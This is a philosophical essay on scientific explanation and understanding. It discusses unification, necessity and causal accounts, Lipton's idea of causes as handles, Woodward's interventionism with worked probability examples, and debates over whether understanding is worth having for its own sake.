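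The difficulty is to count facts. We could join four laws with "and" and call the result one law. Or we could split any law S into two by taking one of its consequences, P, and writing "P" and "if P, then S". Friedman's solution is to count a law as several only if it splits into parts that we could have grounds to accept without thereby having grounds to accept the whole. Let K be the set of laws that scientists accept, and let K-card(A) be the smallest number of unsplittable laws that together say the same as the set A. Then a law S *reduces* A if

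K-card(A ∪ {S}) < K-card(A).

On Friedman's first definition, S explains another law if that law is one of S's independently acceptable consequences and S reduces the set of all such consequences, meaning that adding S lowers the number of independent laws. Suppose the set contains the Boyle-Charles law, Graham's law, Galileo's law and Kepler's laws (counted as one law). Adding their conjunction still leaves four independent laws, so the conjunction explains none of them. Adding the laws of mechanics lowers the number because the four follow from these more basic laws. Friedman then loosened the definition so that a good explanation would still count as one if an irrelevant law were added to it.

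Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, reports that Friedman's account ran into technical difficulties, and proposes counting patterns of argument instead of laws. His examples of a sentence in such a pattern include "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", where homozygous means having two copies of the same gene variant. The instructions are to replace A with the name of a variant and P with a trait, such as sickle-cell anaemia. A full pattern consists of a series of such sentences, the instructions, and a statement of which sentences follow from which. The best set of explanations best balances using few patterns against reaching many conclusions. The patterns must also strictly limit what can fill the gaps, since otherwise one empty pattern would cover every argument.

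This gives a unificationist an answer to the flagpole problem. We already derive the sizes of objects from how people made them or how they grew, which also works for objects that never cast a shadow. Deriving heights from shadows would add another pattern of derivation but hardly any new conclusions.

If understanding is unification, it differs from knowing, since we can know a fact without seeing how it fits with others. Unification also allows for self-evidencing explanations, because one piece of a pattern can be evidence for the whole pattern. Lipton says only "maybe" on whether it allows for the why regress. He worries that a unifying explanation would itself have to be unified, and hence already understood, but adds that a wide pattern might explain a fact even if we couldn't fit that pattern into a wider one.

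Friedman thinks science explains by replacing many puzzling facts with fewer. This is his answer to people who argue that science explains nothing because its most basic facts remain unexplained. The usual answer is that we explain things one at a time, but Friedman thinks this is not quite enough, because a critic can fairly ask what we gain by replacing one puzzle with another. On his view, the remaining facts can be as strange as those of quantum mechanics and still explain the rest. A defender of the causal view can reply that a person who learns what caused an event has gained knowledge even if the number of puzzles stays the same.

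A bigger problem for Friedman is that his definition covers only the explanation of laws. He thought explanations of particular events were comparatively rare in science. But when Lipton learns that Rex tore up the bear, he understands why the room is a mess, and it is hard to see how this reduces the number of independent laws. Kitcher's patterns handle such cases better because their conclusions can describe single events.

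### Seeing that it had to happen

According to the necessity conception, we understand an event when we see that it had to happen. We can know that something happened without knowing that it had to, so the conception passes the first test. It also allows self-evidencing explanations, since H can make E inevitable even when E is our evidence for H. According to Lipton, it fails on the why regress *if* only something that is itself necessary can make another thing necessary, or if we must already know that the first thing is necessary.

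Defenders don't have to accept either condition, as a reader points out in a comment on *What Good is an Explanation? (Part 1)* (2010), a blog post about Lipton's essay. Someone who has just followed the proof that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees sees that they must, given Euclid's axioms, even if she doesn't know why the axioms are true. If we understand necessity as relative to the previous step, the regress is harmless and the entry in the table should be "yes".

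This reply, however, doesn't distinguish causes from effects. The length of a flagpole's shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of light also make it necessary, in this relative sense, that the flagpole is 100 feet high, but the shadow doesn't explain the flagpole's height. Hempel's account of explanation as deduction from laws, which is close to relative necessity, has the same problem.

Chance events are a further problem for the view that explaining an event means showing it had to happen, since nothing makes a uranium atom decay this year. Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, considers whether premises might necessitate a conclusion to some degree, and finds that any measure of the degree would be arbitrary. He concludes that the necessity view appears to allow only deductive explanations. Anyone who holds it must then either deny that we can explain chance events or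 hope that physics will turn out to have none.

### How much the tests can decide

The causal conception passes every test. We can know that something happened without knowing what caused it, and we can know that C caused E without knowing what caused C. E can also be an essential part of our evidence that C caused it.

But passing these tests is weak evidence that a theory of understanding is right, although they can eliminate some bad theories. Even a theory that nobody holds, that to understand an event is to know its *effects*, passes every test. We can know that a fuse is burning without knowing what it will set off, so there is a gap between knowing and understanding. We can know that it will cause an explosion without knowing what the explosion will cause, so the regress is harmless. And the burning fuse may be our only evidence that there will be an explosion, so self-evidencing explanations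 are allowed. Yet the explosion does not explain why the fuse is burning. The tests do not cover the direction of explanation, which Lipton takes up separately.

He also says that the five conceptions are compatible. Different explanations may give different kinds of understanding, and a single explanation may give several. For example, the kinetic theory identifies the cause of a gas's pressure, which is molecules hitting the walls of the container, and also unifies the gas laws. So if a conception fails a test, that shows at most that some understanding is of another kind. Familiar comparisons might give some understanding even though much of physics does not use them.

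Kitcher argues further that we sometimes need unification to tell which causes matter. Chemists explain why neon forms no compounds by saying that its outermost shell of electrons is full. When neon meets another substance, the complete causal history includes the full shells along with countless other details about the molecules, and nothing in that one encounter marks the shells as the important part. Chemists pick them out because they have a general theory, covering many substances, on which atoms bond by transferring or sharing electrons. If Kitcher is right, the causal conception cannot replace unification, at least for laws. His argument leaves the causal conception more plausible for single events like the torn bear, where people seem able to find the cause without a general theory.

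### Three difficulties for the causal view

One difficulty is that we lack an adequate theory of causation. Lipton's reply is the lesson of the why regress, and he adds that we understand the central ideas of the rival conceptions no better. Friedman's paper supports this, since he admits to having nothing "very illuminating" to say about when one law is acceptable independently of another, and his whole method of counting depends on that notion.

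Another difficulty is that some explanations seem to cite no causes, and Lipton thinks these include physical as well as mathematical ones. Suppose someone throws a bunch of sticks into the air so that they spin and tumble, and we freeze the scene as they fall. Noticeably more of them are near the horizontal than near the vertical, because a stick can be horizontal while pointing in any compass direction, but vertical only by pointing straight up and down.

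Birch (2008), in *"Because" without "Cause"*, pictures the possible directions of a stick as points on a sphere. The share of a sphere's surface within an angle θ of the equator is sin θ. Directions within 45 degrees of the equator are nearer the horizontal than the vertical, and they cover about 0.71 of the surface. From this we can calculate that about 71 sticks in 100 should be nearer the horizontal if all directions are equally likely. Lipton says that the explanation is not causal because geometrical facts cannot be causes.

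Skow disagrees in *Are There Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)?*. If sticks somehow tended to turn horizontal, most would end up nearly horizontal even in a world with one horizontal dimension and one vertical, where neither direction offers more possibilities. The geometry would then be irrelevant. So Lipton's explanation works only if the forces on the sticks favour no direction, which is information about causes. Skow also thinks that information can be causal without naming a cause. If we learn that Huey or Louie broke a window and that Dewey did not, we know something about the cause even though we cannot say who it was.

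Skow's objection is a problem for Birch, who bases the equal chances partly on our having no reason to think one direction more likely than another. If hidden weights were pulling the sticks level, an observer who did not know about them would have the same reason to expect mostly horizontal sticks, but the geometry would not be why they were horizontal. The explanation therefore requires that the sticks really have no preferred direction, not just that we know of none. It also needs the shape of the space of directions to explain why the share is 71 per cent and not 50. To call this causal, Skow has to count any fact that rules out some causal histories as causal information, and Lipton's concession seems more natural than that.

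How much Lipton conceded depends on how common such explanations are. He thought the overwhelming majority of explanations are causal, but Birch argues that much of thermal physics is explained in the same way as the sticks. A gas spreads through its whole container because nearly all possible arrangements of its molecules are spread out that way. With only 100 molecules, if each is equally likely to be in either half, the chance of finding them all in the left half is about one in 10³⁰.

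Lipton faults the rival conceptions for excluding explanations that are plainly good. By the same standard, the example of the sticks counts against the claim that all understanding is knowledge of causes. He accepts that causation cannot account for all understanding. He thinks unification is a promising place to look for the rest, and has some sympathy for necessity. The best support for the causal view therefore comes from the many explanations that cite causes and seem to explain because they do, more than from its perfect score in the table.

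The remaining difficulty is that most causes of an event do not explain it. In Lipton's example, the Big Bang is among the causes of a student's late essay, but citing it does not explain why the essay is late. Lipton calls this more a challenge than a difficulty, and hopes to meet it by looking more closely at what the questioner wants to know. The questioner wants to know why the essay is late rather than on time, and the Big Bang would also have been among the causes of an essay handed in on time. A useful answer has to cite something that made the difference, such as a week in bed with the flu.

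## Why do causes explain, and what has control to do with it?

A student may lose marks because her essay was late, but the lost marks don't explain why it was late. Peter Lipton thinks this asymmetry between causes and effects needs explaining. If explanations are valuable because they give us causal knowledge, we should be able to say why knowing something's causes counts as understanding why it happened, when knowing its effects does not.

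### The case for effects

Knowing a thing's causes is useful, but so is knowing its effects. A person about to swallow some arsenic needs to know what it will do to her much more than she needs to know where it came from. Effects may even tell us more about a thing than its causes do. Calling arsenic poisonous means, roughly, that anyone who eats it will die, and how it got into the cupboard is no part of that meaning. Learning what a thing does helps us understand it, but doesn't tell us why it is there.

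Lipton argues that explaining plays an enormous role in how people think. So we can still ask why people have a practice that favours causes so heavily, even if "explain" is just a word for giving causes, as "bachelor" is a word for unmarried men.

### Do causes explain because they bring things about?

A natural answer is that causes bring about their effects, and not the other way round. Lipton worries that "bring about" just means "cause". If so, the answer is that causes explain because they are causes, which is no better than the medical student's answer about opium.

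A defender could mean the stronger claim that a real tie in the world connects each cause to its effect. David Hume held that we never find such a tie, only events of one kind regularly following events of another. His followers could still agree that our idea of explanation depends on such a tie, and conclude that nobody has ever really explained why anything happens. Lipton finds that conclusion unpalatable, but he is not a committed Humean and has two other objections to the strong reading.

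One problem with the view that causes explain because they are connected to their effects is that the connection holds in both directions. Positing a stronger connection between a spark and a fire doesn't show why the spark explains the fire but the fire doesn't explain the spark. A defender can say that bringing about runs in one direction, as pushing does, but this assumes the asymmetry we wanted to explain.

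The other objection is that something that did not happen can explain something that did. In Lipton's example, he is eating his campfire meal with a stick because he forgot to pack his spoon. This is a good explanation, even though an absent spoon has no especially strong tie to a stick. Some philosophers would say that the explanation refers indirectly to a positive process, such as his hand reaching for the stick. Lipton finds this forced, and it does seem so, since someone could fully describe the movement of his hand without mentioning that he forgot his spoon.

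The same problem arises for theories on which a cause must pass energy, momentum or some similar quantity to its effect. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, nothing passes from the gardener to the plant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* points out that the failure is therefore not a genuine cause on these theories. Anyone who accepts them must either deny that the failure explains the plant's death or allow that some explanations don't cite causes in this sense.

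### Causes as handles

Lipton prefers to say that causes explain because they can make the difference between something happening and not happening. If he had packed the spoon, he would not be using the stick. This links explanation to control, because we control an effect through causes it would not occur without. He calls causes "handles". Preventing the student's flu might have got her essay in on time, but changing the mark it later received could not have.

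The idea of a handle matters because claims about what makes a difference can also run backward, from effect to cause. For example, we can reasonably infer that if a galaxy's light had not been red-shifted, the galaxy would not have been receding. But the red shift doesn't explain the recession, because it is not a handle on it. If we used a device to shift the light back on its way to the telescope, the galaxy would go on receding just as fast.

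Lipton offers four considerations in favour of this view. The first is that it accounts for our obsession with explaining, since knowing what we could change is so important for us. People also ask about many things they will never change, such as the death of the dinosaurs. Lipton replies that it is hard to predict which causes we will one day be able to control, so it makes sense to look for causes in general. A habit that began for practical reasons can also extend to cases where it has no practical use.

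Control seems to require knowledge of effects as well as causes, since nobody should change something without knowing what the change will do. But the fact that heat makes mercury rise can answer two questions. A person holding a heater can use it to work out what the heater will do, and a person who sees that the mercury has risen and wants to lower it can use it to find out what to change. Someone who asks why the mercury rose is in the second position, and only the causes of the rise offer a way to control it. This is probably the best way to read Lipton's answer, and it removes much of the puzzle about effects.

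But our obsession with explaining is weak evidence. Anyone who thinks explaining has some other purpose, such as Douglas, who thinks it helps produce new predictions, can also say that we now explain things even when doing so isn't useful. Lipton's other considerations are better evidence because they concern which causes we accept as explanations.

### Foxes and rabbits

Not every cause makes a difference. In an example Lipton takes from Alan Garfinkel, a fox kills a rabbit in a place with many foxes. We could explain the death by where this fox was shortly beforehand, or by the large number of foxes. Both are causes, but if this fox had not killed the rabbit, another probably would have.

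Some invented figures show how much each cause matters. Suppose that with many foxes about, the rabbit's risk of being killed is 0.95 if this fox is near and 0.90 if it is not. With few foxes about, the risk is 0.20. Then the differences are:

- this fox near rather than elsewhere: 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05
- many foxes rather than few: 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75

The number of foxes makes fifteen times as much difference. It is also the better explanation of why the rabbit died, as Lipton's view implies, and the more useful thing to control, since a warden who wanted to protect rabbits would achieve little by removing one fox.

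He admits that the example is not clear-cut, because we often feel that the actual killer explains something too. He suggests that a cause may have to make a difference to explain *why* something happened, but not to explain *how* it happened.

The same figures give another possible reason for the feeling. The other foxes all miss the rabbit one time in ten, and all the foxes together miss it one time in twenty, so if they hunt independently, this fox must miss half the time. Had the others stayed away, the rabbit's risk would have been 0.50 with this fox near and zero without it. We can therefore say that this fox made a difference of 0.05 or 0.50, depending on whether the other foxes hunt.

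### Why this rather than that?

A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. The alternative that follows "rather than" is called the foil, and a cause that explains a fact relative to one foil may not explain it relative to another. Lipton uses this in *Making a Difference* to explain why different people want different explanations of the same event. An Indian peasant may blame a famine on drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. They need not disagree, because the drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why the famine happened in India rather than in some other country.

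The fact and the foil can be compatible. Smith developed paresis and Jones did not, but Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones's. We explain the contrast by saying that only Smith had untreated syphilis, not by explaining Smith's paresis and then showing that it ruled out Jones's. If another man, Doe, also had untreated syphilis but stayed well, Smith's syphilis does not explain why Smith rather than Doe developed paresis. Explaining contrasts also helps with the problem that paresis raised for Hempel, because Smith's syphilis made the difference between him and Jones even though it did not make his paresis likely.

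David Lewis proposed that we explain a contrast by citing a cause of the fact, one that would not have caused the foil if the foil had occurred. In 1979 he went to Monash University rather than to Oxford because Monash had invited him. His wish to visit friends does not explain his choice, because he had friends in both places. Lipton objects that Lewis's condition is too easy to meet. Smith's syphilis would not have caused paresis in Doe, so on Lewis's proposal it explains why Smith rather than Doe developed paresis, even though both had syphilis. And if Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still meet the condition but would not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford.

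Lipton requires an actual difference between the two cases, namely a cause of the fact with nothing corresponding to it in the case of the foil. He notes that this closely resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares two cases that share every possible cause except one. If the effect occurs only where that possible cause is present, she can infer that it is a cause.

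He also lists what his account leaves open. It has no general definition of a corresponding cause, and no rule for when two cases differ in several ways, some of which work against each other. It also works smoothly only when there are two actual cases, such as Smith and Jones. Asking why a thermometer rose rather than fell compares what one thermometer did with what it might have done.

His remarks about Mill suggest a way round this last problem. Ideally, we would compare Smith with himself as he would have been without paresis. Nobody can observe that, so we use Jones as a substitute. It is also hard to say what would have been different earlier if Smith had stayed well. As Lewis observed, such backward questions are very indefinite. If a match had not lit, perhaps nobody would have struck it, or perhaps it would have been damp. Comparing Smith with Jones is more definite, because we can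 look for whatever Smith had and Jones lacked.

### The event on page 17

Whether a cause explains can also depend on how we describe it. Suppose decayed insulation caused a fire, and page 17 of the accident report mentions the decay. "The insulation had decayed" and "the event mentioned on page 17 caused the fire" refer to the same cause, but only the first explains the fire. Lipton suggests that a description explains when changing the features it mentions would have made a difference. Sound insulation would have prevented the fire, but leaving the decay out of the report would not have.

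This works for page 17 but not for another of his examples, the useless answer that something happened "because of its causes". Without causes, the fire presumably would not have happened, so having causes does make a difference. We can rule this answer out by requiring that the explanation mention something we could settle without already settling whether the effect occurs. An electrician can replace the insulation and then see whether there is a fire, but nobody can first decide whether the fire has causes and then see whether it breaks out.

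### Setting a value and observing it

The philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation and explanation makes the idea of a handle much more exact. The short version in *Flagpoles anyone?* (Woodward, 2022) is that X causes Y if and only if some possible intervention that changes X would also change Y. X and Y are variables, meaning anything that can take at least two values, such as a temperature or whether somebody took a drug.

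An intervention on X is more than just any change to X. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has to meet four conditions:

- it alone determines the value of X, overriding X's usual causes;
- it does not affect Y except through X;
- nothing that affects Y by another route causes it;
- it leaves Y's other causes as they were.

Drug trials show why the conditions matter. If patients recover because being given a pill raises their hopes, handing out pills affects recovery by a route other than the drug. If doctors give the drug only to patients who are already improving, the patients' health affects both who gets the drug and who recovers. In either case, the patients who took the drug may do better even if it is useless.

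The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a value from setting it. P(Y = y | X = x) is the probability that Y has the value y, given that we observe X to have the value x. P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is the probability that Y would have the value y if an intervention set X to x.

We can use this notation to restate the flagpole problem. Suppose that half the poles in a town are 100 feet high and half are 80 feet, and that the sun is at an angle that makes each shadow three-quarters as long as its pole. The shadows are then 75 and 60 feet long. If H is the height of a pole and S the length of its shadow,

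P(H = 80 | S = 60) = 1

P(H = 80 | do(S = 60)) = 0.5

P(S = 60 | do(H = 80)) = 1

Anyone who finds a 60-foot shadow can be sure that the pole is 80 feet high. But if she picks a pole at random and makes its shadow 60 feet long, perhaps by shining a lamp on the end of it, the pole is as likely to be 100 feet high as it was before. Sawing 20 feet off a 100-foot pole, however, does shorten its shadow to 60 feet. So she can control the shadow by changing the height, but not the reverse. The same test shows why the barometer does not explain the storm, because forcing its needle down does not change the weather.

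The size of the difference that a cause makes is the value Y would have with X set to one value, minus the value it would have with X set to another, in the same background conditions. For events that either happen or don't, we can use probabilities. In the example of the foxes,

P(death | do(fox near), many foxes) − P(death | do(fox away), many foxes) = 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05.

This assumes the invented figures are the risks we would find if we moved the fox ourselves. Observed risks could be different. If foxes gather around sick rabbits, for example, records of deaths would lead us to overestimate the difference a fox makes.

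Lipton's foil corresponds to the alternative value of X in such a subtraction, or to the value of Y that goes with it. We no longer need a second thermometer, because we compare what the same mercury would do if we heated it and if we cooled it. We also don't have to ask what would have been different earlier, because we start by changing the possible cause and then ask what would have followed.

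For Woodward, an explanation has to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. Its strength is

E = λ / (2πε₀r),

where λ is the charge on each metre of wire, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Doubling the charge would double the field, and doubling the distance would halve it. Painting the wire would do nothing, so its colour has no place in the explanation. The formula follows from Coulomb's law, which also tells us what the field would be if someone bent the wire into a loop.

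Hempel required an explanation to include a law of nature, but Woodward requires only a generalisation that holds under some interventions. For example, a spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far we stretch it, until we stretch it so far that it breaks. This generalisation is too limited to count as a law, but it still explains why a spring within its limits pulls as hard as it does. Generalisations that hold under a wider range of interventions let us answer more questions and so, on this view, explain more.

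### Does this explain the direction?

An intervention is itself a cause, since it changes the variable we intervene on. Woodward admits that anyone puzzled by the direction of causation will therefore find his account "less than fully satisfying". We can find out that a pole's height causes the length of its shadow by sawing the pole shorter and seeing the shadow shrink, but only if we already understand what it means for the saw to shorten the pole and not the reverse.

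Woodward also looks to patterns that often go with causal direction. For example, the sun's angle changes through the day while the pole's height stays the same. If height and angle are the causes, they can vary independently, and the shadow depends on both. Machine learning researchers have recently used this kind of independence to infer causal direction from data without an experiment. *Running up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, a reply to Woodward, objects that any connection between statistical independence and causal direction is contingent. Woodward agrees that nothing guarantees these patterns in every possible world. He claims only to identify which features of our world support our judgments about causal direction, not to say what causal direction consists in.

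This limits what Lipton can claim. If we assume that causation has a direction, he can reasonably say that explanation follows it because we want to control things and can do so only through their causes. He does not explain why causation has a direction, but he does not have to, since the why regress shows that an explanation can be good even if it relies on something unexplained.

### Causes nobody can move

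Lipton's own example of the red shift is awkward for a theory about control, because nobody can change the speed of a galaxy. He replies that the speed still made the difference between that amount of red shift and another. This reply does not require anyone to be able to act.

The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price tied causation more closely to action. On their theory, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They saw a difficulty with causes no one can control, such as the friction between continental plates that caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. Seismologists can build models of the plates, though, and Menzies and Price argued that the real plates resemble the models in the relevant respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that small models can miss causes that matter only at full size. A useful model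 therefore has to work by the same causes as the real plates, and we can't explain what "same causes" means using only our experience of acting.

Woodward's interventions don't require an agent, and natural events can count if they meet the conditions. But the moon's effect on the tides is a difficult case, because any massive body that could shift the moon might also pull on the sea directly, and then the change would not be an intervention. Woodward answers that we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen if only the moon's pull changed. For instance, if the moon were twice as far away, its effect on the tides would be about one-eighth as strong.

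This seems right, but it weakens the link with control. The moon's pull explains the tides because the tides would be different if the pull were, whether or not anything could change it. Control may still be why people first became interested in causes, as Lipton suggests.

The state of the entire universe is a harder case still, because nothing outside the universe could intervene on it. Pearl thought that if we include the whole universe in our model, "causality disappears because interventions disappear". Others reply that we can suppose the universe had been in a different state and use the laws of nature to work out what would have followed. If Pearl is right, the universe's earlier state cannot cause its later one under Woodward's theory, although many people would expect the earlier state to explain the later one if anything does.

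### When another cause was waiting

A gunman shoots and kills a man. If he had not fired, a second gunman would have killed the man at the same moment. The first gunman's shot makes no difference to whether the man dies, but it plainly causes his death.

Some people who define causes by interventions deal with this by combining two interventions. They hold fixed that the second gunman did not shoot, and ask what would have happened if the first had not fired either. The man would have lived, so the first shot was the cause. Similarly, when a backup gene takes over from a gene they switch off, geneticists keep the backup inactive, then switch the main gene on and off to see whether the trait changes. We also did this for the fox when we kept the other foxes away and got 0.50 instead of 0.05. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the method handles many such cases, though not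 all.

Michael Strevens defines making a difference without asking what would have happened without the cause. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his theory, we start with a full physical account of what led to an event, from which we can deduce that it occurred. Then we remove or weaken every detail that the deduction doesn't need. The details that remain are the ones that made a difference. If a rock breaks a window, we remove its exact path, because the rock would still have broken the window on a slightly different path. This may seem to deal with backup causes, since we start with what actually led to the event.

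But suppose that Billy's rock breaks a bottle just before Suzy's rock reaches the same spot. We could weaken the premise that Billy threw to the premise that Billy or Suzy threw, and still deduce that the bottle broke. Strevens rules out such combinations when the physical processes are too dissimilar. To keep Suzy out of the explanation, he seems to have to call the two throws too dissimilar, even though they may be nearly identical except in their timing. The encyclopedia entry doesn't treat this as obviously wrong, but says that a more principled basis for such judgments would be desirable.

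The method of holding other causes fixed gives the right answer about who killed the man, but it takes us further from control. A bodyguard who knew about both gunmen could not have saved him by stopping only the first. Stopping the first would have worked if the second had done nothing, but knowing that would not have helped her. A court would want to know whose bullet it was. The first gunman's shot interests us as an explanation of the death, though it should interest us little if explanations were good only for showing what we could have changed. Lipton therefore has reason to allow that explaining how something happened has a value that does not depend on making a difference.

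### Knowing what would have happened, but not how

If we judged explanations by how many what-if questions they answer, very detailed ones would tend to win. A description of every molecule in the rabbit and the foxes would answer many more than a remark about the number of foxes. Critics of Woodward, including Laura Franklin-Hall, have argued that his account implies lower-level explanations are always better. Woodward disputes this, but the criticism raises the possibility that a person could know the answers to a great many what-if questions and still not understand.

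Siegel, in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, accepts Woodward's account of explanation but argues that understanding requires something more. He uses a story from David Lewis, in which Lewis writes a letter of recommendation that gets a candidate a job. The candidate meets a partner there, and they have children and grandchildren. None of this would have happened without the letter.

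Suppose someone who doesn't know this background hears only that Lewis's letter caused the candidate's grandchildren to exist. The statement is true, and she can infer from it that without the letter there would have been no grandchildren, but she would probably be baffled until she heard about the job, the partner and the children.

She could have learned just as much about the causes and stayed baffled. In another version, she learns that the letter caused the grandchildren to exist, that Lewis wrote it because the candidate's dissertation impressed him, that he sent it by post, and that an admirer of his sat on the hiring committee. Siegel argues that these facts answer as many what-if questions as the story of the job and the marriage, but don't show how a letter could lead to grandchildren. Woodward and Lewis say that merely stating that the letter caused the grandchildren to exist is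 misleading because the connection is fragile, meaning that almost any small change would have broken it. The story of the job and the marriage describes the same fragile connection, so fragility can't explain why that story is better.

The example shows that understanding doesn't depend on the amount of information, but it is less clear that it requires something beyond information about causes. Every detail added in the hiring committee version concerns how the candidate got the job, so the listener still doesn't know what happened between the job and the grandchildren. Siegel anticipates this with a version that mentions events all along the way: the letter got the candidate a job, the candidate met Y in 1991, A and B were born, and then the grandchildren were born. This is still puzzling, but it doesn't say that Y became the candidate's partner or that A and B were their children, so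 the listener can't tell whether A and B would have been born if the candidate had never met Y. As with page 17 of the accident report, the descriptions refer to the right events but leave out the features that made the difference.

Siegel proposes that a person understands an outcome when she grasps each event as "bearing on" it, the way a reader grasps the events of a story in light of its ending. He treats this way of thinking as basic and does not define it further, so he says more about when understanding occurs than about what it is. Lipton's distinction between why and how may be enough for this example. The letter explains why the grandchildren exist, and the job, the marriage and the children explain how a letter could have had that result. Someone who hears only about the letter knows what could have prevented the grandchildren, but could still reasonably ask how it led to them.

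## Is understanding worth having for its own sake?

Hardly anyone who asks why the dinosaurs died hopes to change anything, so control can't be the only reason people want to know why things happen. Some philosophers conclude that understanding is worth having even if it leads to nothing else, though some psychologists suspect that it only feels that way. Peter Lipton argued in his essay that explanations are good because they give understanding, but later argued that we can often have that understanding without an explanation.

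### Science as an end

Michael Strevens opens his book *Depth* (2008) by saying that if science provides anything of intrinsic value, it is explanation. He grants that prediction and control are useful, but says that people who pursue science as an end want understanding, which he describes as contact between a tiny, short-lived creature and the universe. Lombrozo quotes this beside Hempel's 1962 remark that science is motivated by curiosity, which Hempel also calls a "deep concern to know the world".

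Neither passage is much of an argument. Strevens's claim is conditional, and Hempel describes what motivates scientists without showing that it should. One way to build an argument is to suppose that an explanation has no use and ask whether we would still have a reason to want it. Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, does this with the extinction of the dinosaurs, which fascinates us even if explaining it is of no use. But a critic can reply that this shows only that we are curious, and curiosity is a poor guide to value, since people are also very curious about gossip. So anyone who thinks understanding is good in itself should be able to say what is good about it.

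### What does understanding add to knowledge?

Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, surveys the main attempts to explain why we prefer understanding to mere knowledge. He first clarifies the comparison. If understanding is a kind of knowledge, as Lipton thought, asking why it is better than knowledge is like asking why jogging is better than exercise. Also, not every piece of understanding is better than every piece of knowledge, since understanding why a feather fell one way rather than another seems worth less than knowing that God exists, if he does.

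It is fairer to compare understanding something with only knowing the corresponding facts. In an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a man comes home to find that his house has burned down, and the fire chief tells him that faulty wiring caused it. He now knows the cause, but if he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, he doesn't seem to understand why his house burned down.

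This seems to count against Lipton's view that understanding why something happened is usually just knowing what caused it. I think Lipton can reply that the man needs to know more about the causes, for instance that a loose connection can get hot enough to set fire to the wood around it. Understanding would then come in degrees, and the man would have very little of it.

Linda Zagzebski holds that understanding is better than ordinary factual knowledge because it is transparent. We can know something without knowing that we know it, she says, but we can't understand something without understanding that we do. J. D. Trout's examples count against this. People once thought they saw how black bile caused melancholy, and some still think they see how the stars affect their fortunes. They could not tell by introspection that they were wrong. Grimm suggests that they saw only how the parts of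 their own picture fitted together. He calls this *subjective* understanding, and says that *objective* understanding also requires the picture to be accurate.

Pritchard thinks understanding is valuable because it is always an achievement, and achievements are worth pursuing for their own sake. A visitor to Chicago can learn where the Sears Tower is just by asking, but nobody can understand something without doing some of the work. Grimm replies that in the example of the house, the fire chief did most of the work. The owner may deserve credit for following the chief's account, but not for its truth, since he would have followed a false story about a cigarette just as easily. Plenty of ordinary knowledge is also an achievement, such as when a detective finds out who committed a murder after months of work. Some understanding, on the other hand, takes almost no effort, since anyone who sees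 a knee hit an inkwell understands at once why the ink spilled.

Grimm suggests that a mind that understands reflects the world more deeply. A student who accepts on her teacher's word that force equals mass times acceleration has a true belief, but one who grasps that doubling the force on a cart doubles its acceleration, and that doubling its mass halves the acceleration, has also taken in how these quantities depend on one another. Grimm compares the student who only accepts the formula to the Tortoise in a story by Lewis Carroll. The Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument, and also accepts that if they are true, the conclusion must be true. But he never sees that the conclusion follows, however many such statements Achilles writes down for him to accept.

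This is the most convincing of the three proposals, because it doesn't depend on how understanding feels or how hard we worked for it. But the knowledge that deepens the reflection is also what we would need to control the cart. Grimm himself finds it easier to doubt that we value understanding for purely intellectual reasons than to doubt that we value it for practical ones. His proposal identifies what we would be valuing in the case of the dinosaurs, where there is nothing left to control. It gives no further argument to someone who doesn't see why a deeper reflection of the world is good.

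### Where the feeling might come from

The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues in *Explanation as Orgasm* (1998) that the pleasure of finding an explanation leads people to build useful theories even when they have no use in mind, just as sexual pleasure leads animals to reproduce even when they aren't trying to have offspring. Lombrozo also thinks explaining is indirectly useful. She cites experiments in which people who explain learn more than people who only study, and says the psychology of explanation also shows why explanations "may feel like ends in themselves".

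This is a debunking argument, one that explains why we hold a belief without assuming it is true. If Gopnik is right, we would feel drawn to explanations even if understanding had no value of its own, so the feeling is weak evidence that understanding has such value.

But a useful origin doesn't show that something has only instrumental value. Parents probably love their children because natural selection favoured parents who did, but nobody concludes that children matter only as a way of passing on genes. Friendship and the enjoyment of music may have useful origins too. If the debunking argument showed that understanding has no intrinsic value, it would show the same of nearly everything else people value for its own sake.

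The argument does give us a reason to separate understanding from the pleasure that comes with it. Suppose a drug could give someone the feeling of understanding why the dinosaurs died, without her learning anything about it. I doubt many curious people would take it instead of reading about the asteroid. They want to know why the dinosaurs died, and they welcome the feeling mainly as a sign that they know.

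Jonathan Kvanvig has suggested nearly the opposite, that making sense of things is valuable because it satisfies our natural desire to do so and thereby brings inquiry to a proper end. Grimm replies that this may be backwards, since we may want to make sense of the world because doing so is good. He adds that we want to actually make sense of it, so an astrologer who feels satisfied ought to keep looking. Still, he finds it plausible that people also want subjective understanding for its own sake, even when their picture of the world is wrong.

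### What the word is for

Hannon asks why people need the concept of understanding. Edward Craig argued that we say people "know" things to point out good sources of information. Hannon proposes that we say people "understand" why something is so to point out good explainers. We want explanations but can't work them all out ourselves, so we need to know whom to ask.

His test case is a politician who has memorised a paragraph about greenhouse gases for a speech. The politician can recite a correct explanation of climate change, but we wouldn't say he understands it. Hannon's account fits this case, because a good explainer can also answer follow-up questions, put the explanation in her own words, recognise a wrong one, and often say what would have happened if things had been different. It also fits the owner of the burned house, who could repeat what the fire chief told him but couldn't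 explain how wiring starts fires.

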